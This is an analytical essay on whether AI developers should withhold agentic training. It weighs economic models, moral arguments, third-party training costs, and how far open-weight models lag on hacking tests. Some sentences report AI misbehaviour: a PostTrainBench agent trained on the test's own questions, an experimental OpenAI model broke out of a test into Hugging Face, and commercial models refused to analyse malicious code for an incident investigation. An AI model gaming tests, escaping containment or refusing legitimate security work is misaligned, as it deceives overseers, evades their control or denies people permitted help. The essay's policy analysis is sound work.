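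Neither paper discusses withholding, but the formulas can be applied to it. Without a safety floor, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever level it starts from, so if the generalist leaves out all safety work for agents, final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25. In this example, then, withholding makes agents less safe when no rule applies to third parties. If a rule does set a floor, a specialist starting from zero can profitably meet it up to 0.5. Above that it would lose money, so withholding under a stricter rule results in no agents being built. The game has one specialist, who obeys the law, so the result is weak evidence about criminals or about builders in a country without the rule.

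It also depends on the assumption that a unit of safety is worth the same however safe the product already is. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes diminishing returns instead. In its model, one provider supplies several competing firms, which bear the costs of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Each firm's accident costs fall as the total amount of safety-training data grows, whether the provider or the firm collected it, but each additional example helps less. A firm that starts with a less safe model therefore has a reason to collect more data itself, and may make up for much of the data the provider left out.

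Tsoy finds that weak regulation does not backfire in this setting. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little because it does not capture the full value of its work. Strict rules can reduce profits enough to slow adoption or drive the provider out.

The difference between the two models that matters for withholding is whether third parties replace missing safety work. They have a commercial reason to replace it when their own accidents cost them money. But Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, where most of the damage may fall on people who aren't the firm's customers.

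Both models fit open weights poorly because they assume that the original developer earns something from the finished product. When a developer gives its model away and takes no share of the revenue, δ is zero. The generalist in Laufer and colleagues' game would then do no safety work even without regulation, so a rule for specialists could not make it do less. A developer that does safety work on a free model must have a reason other than a share of the revenue.

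### Does "someone else will do it" excuse doing it?

The case against withholding uses the familiar excuse that if the careful developer doesn't build agents, someone else will. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly points out that another scientist will take the job if he refuses.

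If "someone else will do it anyway" is a valid excuse, it excuses almost anything, because there is always somebody willing to be a hired killer or a torturer. Most people therefore don't take it seriously, but Glover thought that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to refute.

Glover distinguished the scientist's argument from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, yet the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. The same reasoning applies to a developer who says that one more agent on a crowded market makes no noticeable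 difference. It doesn't refute the scientist's argument, because the total harm is the same whether he takes the job or not.

Asking what would happen if everyone acted this way doesn't help either. Glover drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a full description of the act must include the fact that someone equally qualified would take the job. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the result would be the same as if this scientist accepted. Leaving out such facts can lead to dangerous conclusions. A country that ignores how others will respond may decide that it should disarm, and be destroyed because it was the only one that did.

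Glover put more weight on side effects. If the scientist refuses the job, he could do useful research elsewhere, which the person who would take his place might not choose to do. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, while a rejected applicant's complaints about the job market would not. He can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

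These effects depend on who is refusing. Glover noted that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, while an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have little reason to refuse the job. A leading AI company is closer to Russell's position, because competitors, customers and governments watch what it releases.

Glover called side effects that build on themselves "spirals". For example, when people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. Krueger's tipping point for what the field regards as normal would start such a spiral. Glover warned that nobody can predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow, so it is easy to invoke one without evidence. Gan (2026) models competing laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and finds that when one laboratory restrains itself,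 its rivals slow down only part of the way.

Many people would refuse the weapons job whatever the side effects. Glover associated this view with Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person takes no part in lies, even if lies come to rule the world. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar view. He imagined a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and the soldiers offer to free nineteen if the traveller shoots one. Williams claimed only that it isn't obvious the traveller should accept, not that he should refuse. He argued that people lose their integrity if they treat their own moral feelings as mere discomfort to weigh against other consequences.

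Glover was not persuaded. He argued that people can decide on reflection that a feeling is mistaken without losing their integrity, as an atheist might with lingering guilt about missing church. He also thought the view relied on a doubtful distinction between doing harm and knowingly letting it happen. In his view, we may admire someone who cannot bring himself to shoot and still think he made the wrong choice.

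William MacAskill (2014) later turned the excuse into a method for choosing a career in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He argues that the difference a person makes is what she achieves minus what her replacement would have achieved. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. By the same reasoning, an engineer at a petrochemical company adds little to carbon emissions if an equally good engineer would have taken the job, and she may do much good by giving away her salary. MacAskill doesn't extend this to careers such as contract killing, partly because a decent person could hardly go through with it and would lose the ability to influence others.

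The careful developer's case has the same structure, but the replacement is less certain. If the weapons scientist refuses the job, someone else is hired to do all of it, so d = 1 in the break-even condition. If his replacement is equally harmful, the threshold is also 1, and his refusal makes no difference. A developer who claims to be safer than its rivals is making the stronger claim that building agents reduces harm. But the amount of agent use isn't fixed, and if the developer withholds, some of that use may never reappear elsewhere. The claim that "someone else will build one" can therefore be true whether d is 0.9 or 0.1.

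MacAskill also asks who gets hurt. Carbon emissions harm everyone a little, so if an engineer causes slightly lower emissions than her replacement would have, everyone is slightly better off, including the people she seems to harm. An agent's victims are often particular people. Someone who loses their savings because of the careful developer's agent is not helped by the fact that a worse agent would have robbed two strangers. The developer could answer that nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be, so a safer agent lowers everyone's risk. That is true for people who would have faced other agents anyway, but not for those whom no agent would have reached if the developer had withheld agentic training.

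## How hard is it for others to add the missing training?

Two quantities in the break-even condition depend on how hard it is to add agentic training: d, the share of agent use that reappears through other people's agents, and T, the delay before those agents arrive. If one engineer can add the training over a weekend, d will be close to 1 and T close to zero, but if it takes a leading laboratory's budget, most third parties will never try. Based on projects from 2025 and 2026, the computing cost ranges from about thirty dollars to a few million. It depends mostly on how broad an agent the builder wants and whether there is already another agent to copy.

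### Two years of scaffolds without training

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, and Auto-GPT followed about two weeks later. For roughly the next eighteen months, the public had capable language models with little training for long tasks, and many programmers were writing programs that called them in a loop. The period is a rough natural experiment in withholding, although the training was missing because the models' developers did not yet know how to do it well.

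Auto-GPT running on GPT-4 scored poorly on GAIA, a set of research questions that Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues published in November 2023, and its scores fell as tasks got longer. Questions at the easiest of GAIA's three levels take a person about five steps at most, and those at the middle level take about five to ten. Auto-GPT answered 14.4% of the easiest questions, 0.4% of the middle ones and none of the hardest, while people answered 92% overall. GPT-4 did better on the middle level without Auto-GPT, answering 2.6%.

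Software agents started just as low. When SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports, appeared in October 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, fixed just under 2% of the bugs. OpenAI later selected a subset called SWE-bench Verified. Cursor cites scores on that subset of 74.9% for GPT-5 and 73.3% for the much smaller Haiku 4.5, both released in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the gain, because the subset leaves out unfair problems and newer models may have been trained on some of the fixes.

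Missing training was only one of the early agents' limitations. The original GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, or about 32,000 in a more expensive version, so the record of a long task soon stopped fitting. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a single practice attempt can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Later models also had better pretraining.

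The scaffolds were crude too. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it noted that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. Third parties had raised the score tenfold without changing the model, so people who judged scaffolding by Auto-GPT underestimated it. But an agent that completed 28.3% of fairly short bug fixes was still far from reliable enough to work unsupervised.

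The most important difference from today is that third parties could not retrain GPT-4. OpenAI kept the weights, and the open-weight models of 2023 were much weaker. There was also no public recipe for large-scale RL until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the one for its R1 model. The early scaffolds are therefore decent evidence about customers who have access only to a model's outputs, but poor evidence about a company that holds the weights and can look up how others did the training. Golubev and colleagues' experiment is more useful for judging what such a company could do, because it kept the model and tools fixed, and training alone more than tripled the score.

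### Starting from a base model

Prime Intellect, a start-up that offers computing power and training tools, has come closer to the situation that withholding would create. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how its team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, the same base model that Amazon's team used, and did all the post-training itself. The model has 106 billion parameters, of which about 12 billion are active at a time.

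The team began with two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. The first used about 217 billion tokens of worked reasoning, conversation and tool calls, much of it written by DeepSeek-R1. The second added 3.3 billion tokens of examples of agents at work. The team then used RL on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, web research and software repair. The software tasks were bug fixes much like those used by Golubev and colleagues, and each attempt could take up to 200 turns.

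Much of the difficulty was engineering. RL on code requires thousands of small isolated computers, and the standard software for managing them took up to 2.5 seconds to pass on a single command at that scale, so the Prime Intellect team wrote a replacement. They also found that the software generating the attempts and the software updating the model could produce slightly different results from the same parameters, which could crash a run days after it began. The company's announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, describes six months of experiments on performance and stability.

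Prime Intellect's training and preliminary experiments used 512 NVIDIA H200 chips for two months, or about 737,000 chip-hours if the chips ran continuously for 60 days. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the rental price of the slightly older H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour. At that price, the computing would have cost $1.8–2.2 million. H200s usually cost more to rent, and the figure leaves out salaries and the base model, which Prime Intellect got for free.

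Each step of the RL stage used 480 chips for about 25 minutes, or 200 chip-hours, which costs $500–600 at the same price. In that time the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, so one attempt cost 12 to 15 cents. Nearly three quarters of the chips only generated attempts, and the rest updated the model.

On every test the team reported, INTELLECT-3 scored higher than GLM-4.5-Air, the version that the original developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, had post-trained itself. It scored 88.0% against 82.0% on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 69.3% against 61.5% on a set of programming problems. A small company can therefore add reasoning to a base model at least as well as the company that made the model.

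Whether it can add agency as well is less clear. Senghaas and colleagues describe the model as strong on agentic benchmarks too, but the scores they list cover mathematics, programming puzzles, science and general knowledge, and none comes from a long task with tools. Rewards were still rising when they stopped training, and they named more agentic RL and longer tasks as the next steps.

Amazon's team also cut its coding-agent stage short for lack of computing power, so two well-equipped teams that started from the same base model both left the agent training unfinished. One likely reason is the length of the tasks. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites figures from a Microsoft AI training run in which the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and a single turn, while the median attempt at a software task took 93 minutes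 and 249 turns. A team with enough computing power to train a model extensively on mathematics may still have too little to train it much as an agent.

This work should be cheaper for the second team than for the first, because Prime Intellect has released its training software, recipe and practice tasks. Outside contributors have helped bring its public collection to more than 500 sets of tasks. Prime Intellect also used the web-research tasks to train a model with only 4 billion parameters, a run small enough for a university group. The model's reward had clearly increased after fine-tuning on 884 examples and 122 steps of RL.

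However, it is getting harder for a third party to match the leading agents. Lambert, who has led several open post-training projects, argues that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible", much as pretraining was in early 2023. He cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%.

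These are outside estimates, but if they are roughly right, pretraining is no longer the largest stage at those companies. Christiano's 2023 warning assumed that whoever received a large language model would have little work left to do. By these estimates, most of the work of building an agent as good as those companies' agents is now in the training that a withholding developer would leave out.

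Larger models cost more to train. Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model behind Cursor's agent, has about 32 billion active parameters, compared with INTELLECT-3's 12 billion. If computing costs rise in proportion to active parameters, a run with the same number of tokens would cost $5–6 million, not counting any extra cost from longer tasks.

### Starting from a finished agent

Cursor's Composer 2 is a commercial success story for third-party training. It had a different starting point, however.

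Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large body of mostly code, then gradually lengthened the passages it could handle, and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. To check that the extra pretraining was worth the money, the team trained three versions of a smaller model with different amounts of it, then gave each the same fine-tuning and RL. The better a version had become at predicting code, the more reward it earned after RL.

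For the RL stage, Cursor copied its own product as closely as it could. It trained the model on tasks chosen to resemble customers' requests, using the same tools that customers' agents use, connected to a duplicate of the company's servers. Each task ran on its own virtual machine, and the system could manage hundreds of thousands of them per cluster. Few third parties have a product to copy, or knowledge of how programmers use it.

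Cursor also trained the model to write a summary when the record of a task grows too long for it to take in at once, and to continue from that summary. The final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. Leaving something important out of a summary tends to make the task fail, so training makes such omissions less likely. Cursor found that this method caused fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than a separate instruction to condense the record.

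| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (Moonshot: 73.0) | 47.3 (Moonshot: 50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (OpenAI: 75.1) |

The figures in brackets are the original developers' own results, and the rest are from Cursor's tests. CursorBench, the test closest to Cursor's business, consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers. A typical task requires changing 181 lines of code based on a short, vague request, compared with 7 to 10 lines in the public bug-fixing tests. Terminal-Bench covers varied work on a command line. Composer 2 gained 25 points on CursorBench and 11 to 14 on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers bugs in several programming languages, it gained almost nothing over the score reported by Moonshot, Kimi's developer.

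Kimi K2.5 was already a capable agent before Cursor started work on it, because Moonshot had given it agentic training. Composer 2 therefore shows what a funded company can do to specialise an existing agent, but not that the company could have made one from a model released without agentic training. Cursor chose its starting model after testing its knowledge of code, its ability to keep track of a program's state and its running costs, and had no need to pick one without agentic training.

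Cursor found that Composer 2's average attempt and its best of several attempts both improved during RL. The model came to solve problems that it had rarely or never solved before, so a third party could not have fully replaced the RL by having the starting model attempt each task many times and keeping whichever attempt passed the tests. That approach would cost more per task but require no training, and it could be enough if RL mainly made a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already reach, as some researchers think.

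Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, using 25 times as many artificial tasks. For some of these tasks, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it until the original tests pass. A company can create almost unlimited practice material this way, although the model also learned to recover deleted code from leftover files. Cursor also began to correct individual mistakes. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point, records how the reminder changes the model's likely next words, and trains the model to respond that way without the reminder. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 is substantially better at sustained work.

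Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power. If it succeeds, Cursor will no longer depend on what other developers choose to release. A third party that earns enough from agents can become a rival laboratory, and the original developer's decisions about agentic training will then no longer affect it.

### When an AI agent does the training

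A team without expert staff may be able to give the job to an AI agent. PostTrainBench measures how well this works. An agent such as Claude Code receives a small base model, one target test, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 chip. It must find its own data and write its own training programs. Rank and colleagues used four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, medical advice and function calling. They compared the resulting models with the official versions, which the developers had post-trained themselves.

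In March 2026 the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions. The untrained base models scored 7.5% when asked directly, but 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the agent's improvement therefore came from getting the models to answer in the right format, which Rank and colleagues expected to be the easy part. They thought closing the rest of the gap would probably require RL, new methods or distillation from a stronger model. Agents mostly used plain supervised fine-tuning, and only those based on Claude tried RL.

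The agents did much better on function calling, where a model has to turn a request into a correct call to a piece of software. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on this test, while Google's own version scored 67%. Another small model reached 91%, compared with 84% for the official release. These comparisons are uneven because Google had trained a general assistant, while the agent had trained for one test. The same agent also repeatedly trained on the test's own questions. An automatic judge gave the runs it detected the base model's score, but it may have missed some.

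Making a single correct function call is also much easier than completing a long-horizon task. Golubev and colleagues' model kept getting single calls wrong before they trained it, and an AI agent can now teach a model to make them correctly for up to $30 in chip rental. The expensive RL is for training a model to choose the right call 200 times in a row and recover from wrong ones, which none of the seven tests measures.

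Scores rose quickly during 2026. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent. In *Import AI 468*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports August scores of 34.1% for Claude Opus 5, 41.8% for Claude Fable 5, and 44.7% for Opus 5 inside Locus, research software from the start-up Intology. These three scores are comparable because all come from the ten-hour, single-chip test. They are less comparable with the March figure because the benchmark has been revised, but the official models' average is still 51.1%. Clark expected an agent to pass that average before the end of the year.

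Intology also ran Locus with more than 4,000 H100-hours. The models it trained collectively scored 51.6% on a variant called PostTrainBench+, ahead of the official version of Qwen3-1.7B. This score shouldn't be compared with the ten-hour results because the benchmark is different. At the same rental price, that much computing costs more than $10,000, which is a large sum for a hobbyist but trivial for a company. A few years ago, getting these test results required a team of specialists.

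This approach also seems feasible for larger models. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had an automated system post-train a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model over several weeks without human intervention. The resulting model scored 0.86 in a public reasoning competition, ranking eighth of about 4,000, while the best human entry scored 0.87. The system also detected that its internal measure of progress had stopped matching the competition's score in its weakest area, the sort of problem that usually takes an experienced researcher to spot.

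That result came from a reasoning competition, and nobody has shown the same for long agent tasks. But the evidence suggests that know-how is weakening as a barrier faster than computing power is, since an AI agent can write the training program but can't shorten a 93-minute practice attempt.

### Copying somebody else's agent

Distillation avoids most of that practice by fine-tuning the model on recordings of a working agent, so it doesn't have to learn what a successful attempt looks like by trial and error.

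SERA, a coding agent that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in January 2026, shows how cheap it can be to add agentic training. Ai2's researchers had an open-weight agent from Z.ai's GLM family make changes to existing software projects, then describe each change and try to reproduce it from the description. They kept an attempt if enough of its lines matched the original change. Because this check requires no tests, almost any code can serve as training material. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on records of the agent's work. The best version solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified after about 40 chip-days, and Ai2 estimated that its method was 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning for the same performance.

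At $2.50 to $3 per chip-hour, 40 chip-days cost less than $3,000. Golubev and colleagues had used RL to bring a model more than twice the size to 39.0%. The two projects started from different models, so this is not a controlled comparison, but copying gave a small team a better agent than long RL training had given another team a few months earlier.

The recordings have to come from an agent someone has already trained. If every developer withheld agentic training, no such agent would exist, and a third party could only record an untrained model's attempts. Golubev and colleagues got a real gain this way before they began RL, but a model that fails at nearly all long tasks produces almost no successful attempts at them to learn from. Further progress would require RL and its costs.

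If one developer withholds agentic training, people can still distill it from trained agents that other developers sell. Those developers' terms of use may forbid distillation, but the GLM models are open-weight, so nobody can stop people from using copies they already have. Even if every developer agreed to withhold agentic training from future releases, today's open-weight agents could still be used as teachers.

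They could probably also teach a model stronger than themselves. A frontier model released without agentic training would have more knowledge than the teacher, and might mostly need to learn how to work in a loop, such as running the tests, reading the error and trying something else. Amazon's team used other models' agent records this way at the start of its training. A student that only imitates will pick up the teacher's weaknesses, so the builder would still need RL to get the most out of the stronger model. How much RL that would take is one of the larger unknowns in this dispute.

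### What expert retraining can add

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a skilled and well-funded third party might do with it. Its researchers used the company's own RL tools to make the larger version as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the retrained model remained less capable than OpenAI's o3, a closed model from earlier that year, and below the level that the company's safety policy treats as high risk. It added little capability beyond that of other open-weight models.

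This suggests that the underlying model limits what post-training can achieve, even when experts do it. But OpenAI had already given gpt-oss agentic training, so there was less left to add than in a model released without it. OpenAI also had an interest in finding the release safe, though it published its method and asked outside experts to review it.

Clark describes a similar test by the start-up Thinking Machines before it released Inkling, an open-weight model. The company fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models did. That test removed refusals and did not try to add skills, so it is even further from testing how hard it is to add missing agentic training. A more direct test would give an outside team a base model and a fixed budget, then measure how good an agent the team could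 build.

### Who the barrier stops

The most expensive project cost more than 70,000 times as much in computing as the cheapest. All costs are calculated at $2.50 to $3 per chip-hour, although the projects did not all use the same chips.

| Project | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run in Rank and colleagues' test | 10 | $25–30 | A small model trained for one test |
| Ai2's SERA | About 960 | $2,400–2,900 | A coding agent copied from a stronger one |
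| Locus with the larger budget | Over 4,000 | Over $10,000 | Small models that together beat an official release |
| INTELLECT-3 | Up to 737,000 | $1.8–2.2 million | A strong reasoner with unfinished agent training |

Rival laboratories are not affected, since they do their own agentic training on their own models. Funded product companies can pay these costs. Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3 about four months after Z.ai released the base model, and Cursor released Composer 2 about two months after Kimi K2.5 came out. A company that had to add all of the agentic training to a frontier-sized model would probably need longer, and its agent might be worse than those of the leading laboratories. But customers will pay for an agent that is good at one job, and training a model for one job is the part of post-training that third parties do best. Lambert notes that developers now often train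 many specialist models and merge them into one, so a company with a single product may need only one such specialist.

Hobbyists and small research groups can't produce a broad, reliable agent from a large base model. Most of them don't own enough hardware even to run a model with a trillion parameters. They can produce narrow agents from small models, and good coding agents if they have a better one to copy. For this group, withholding has the effect its advocates want only if most other developers withhold too.

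The same is true of individuals who want an agent for fraud or intrusion, except that they may want only one skill. A single skill is cheap to train if a computer can check the results, and expensive or impossible to train if the only test is to try it on real victims. A state-backed group can pay for the broad training as easily as a product company can, so withholding it would delay the group but not stop it.

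The barrier keeps d in the break-even condition low when people with less than a few million dollars try to build a broad agent from a frontier base model. It does little to keep d low for specialised agents, or when people can rent or download an agent that another developer has already trained.

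## How much time does withholding buy when rivals offer trained agents?

Someone who wants an agent doesn't have to build one from a model released without agentic training if another company already offers an agent. Withholding delays that person by the time it takes to add the missing training or the time a rival needs to offer an equally good agent, whichever is shorter. The rival's lag can range from zero to most of a year, depending on who withholds and which rivals will serve the person.

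### One developer or all of them

Suppose only one leading developer withholds agentic training. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had ever observed, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). If either company had left out the agentic training, the other's agent would still have arrived that month. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on the research institute Epoch AI's general capability index, and that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February.

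A customer who can't get an agent from one of these companies can get one from another the same day. If only one developer withholds agentic training, it therefore gains time only if it is ahead of its rivals, and only until they catch up.

Closed developers refuse certain requests and can ban customers they catch misusing a model, so some people can't rely on them and fall back on open-weight models. Legitimate users sometimes need these models too. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hall describes this incident in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* and cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter,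 a marketplace for AI models, where seven of the ten most-used models in August were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, so the figure is weak evidence about the general public, but it suggests that many developers will switch.

If all the leading closed developers withheld agentic training together, everyone would fall back on open-weight agents, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Glimmer. The delay would be the time these agents need to reach the level the closed agents would have had.

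That could take longer than it does today, because open-weight developers may be learning from closed agents. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, joint withholding would also take away the agent Moonshot copies.

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. The White House's voluntary framework, which reviews some closed models for cyber risk, leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable capabilities. He is probably right that those actors will get such capabilities eventually, but joint withholding could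 still affect how soon they do.

If the open-weight developers also joined the agreement, the delay would depend on how quickly third parties could do the training themselves, given that they could copy today's open-weight agents.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI measured the lag with two kinds of hacking test. In one, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

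The other kind was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

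For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the lag varied much more with the test. It was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when new. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it only 2.2 months behind on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

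*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. When it had to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found a longer lag for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's separate index for hacking.

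Another analysis covered 17 benchmarks. For each score level on each benchmark, it counted the months between the first closed model to reach that level and the first open one. The lag was nearly twice as long on benchmarks with private questions as on those with public ones.

| Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2–3.5 |
| Epoch's general index | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
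| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Short hacking tasks | 4–5 |
| Epoch's hacking index | 6–7 |
| Simulated network attack | Nearly 7 for GLM-5.2, more for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The differences arise partly because developers can train a model on a public benchmark's questions, or on tasks much like them, and developers of open-weight models seem to do this more. Edwards and Emberson say their estimate may be too low for this reason, and also because closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

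Other errors make the lag look too long. People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host the open models so that the developers never see the questions. Some of those companies run the models slightly badly. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models a little because it did not try to get the most out of them.

AISI compared release dates, which also measures the lag at its smallest. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks when it came out, but anyone limited to open weights fell further behind with each better closed model until the next good open release. Edwards and Emberson's daily average includes this growing lag between open releases.

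The network attack is the most relevant of these tests to long-horizon tasks because the model has to keep planning through many dependent steps. AISI considers it weaker evidence than the short tasks, since it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. But METR, an independent evaluator, got a similar result from a different kind of test. It estimates the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For Moonshot's Kimi K2 in November 2025 this was about 58 minutes, roughly the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older.

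A later result was better for the open models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, represents the closed frontier of that month. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four months later, and its weights followed about two weeks after that. Neither model completed the hardest network.

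A reasonable estimate of the lag on long-horizon work is therefore five to eight months. The lag is shorter on general indexes, but they consist mostly of short tasks, on which open models do best.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, an agent with one skill reduced

Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an example of partial withholding. Moonshot made it by giving Kimi K3, its open-weight model from July, much more RL across hundreds of kinds of task, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026). As training continued, the model got better at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software to take control of it. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced this skill to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in the RL. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general programming tasks.

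Moonshot then compared that version with one trained on everything, using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

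| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained on everything | 90.5% |

Training on everything raised the score by 57.2 points, and removing the security data lowered it by only 9.5 points, one sixth of that gain. Most of the improvement came from training that Moonshot did not want to remove, because it also makes the model a better programmer. A developer that wants to withhold hacking skill may therefore have to give up much more of the agent's general ability than Moonshot did.

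Removing the data may matter more on harder problems. It doubled the failure rate on these tasks, from 9.5% for the full version to 19% for the released one. The full version already solved about nine in ten, so there was little room to measure how much better it is.

The cut did even less to limit what the public could get, since anyone could already download DeepSeek's model, which scored 85.7%. Releasing the full version would have raised the best open-weight score in this comparison by 4.8 points. Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and it said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's later results are consistent with that and give no sign that the cut made the lag longer than usual.

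By early December there was no public sign that anyone had restored the missing skill, but the weights had been out for only a month. A malicious group that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet, and other people had little reason to try because DeepSeek's model scored higher. Retraining a model with about three trillion parameters is expensive. But a computer can check whether an exploit works, so this is one of the easier skills to add with RL.

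For advocates of withholding, the increase from 33.3% to 90.5% is more worrying than the cut is reassuring. Moonshot achieved it in about three months by further training a model whose weights were already public. Another company with similar resources could have done the same. General ability at long tasks improved far less, from 55.95% to 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long-horizon programming. The two tests have different scales, but the contrast suggests that a dangerous skill can improve quickly while an agent's overall scores barely change.

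### What defenders can do with a few months

An advocate of withholding can reply that a few months are worth having. The policy researcher Helen Toner makes the best-known version of this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Once someone has built an AI system with a given ability, the cost of building another falls quickly, so trying to keep that ability from everyone else forever would become more invasive and less effective each year. But there is a period, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer, when only a few developers have the ability and everyone can see that it will spread.

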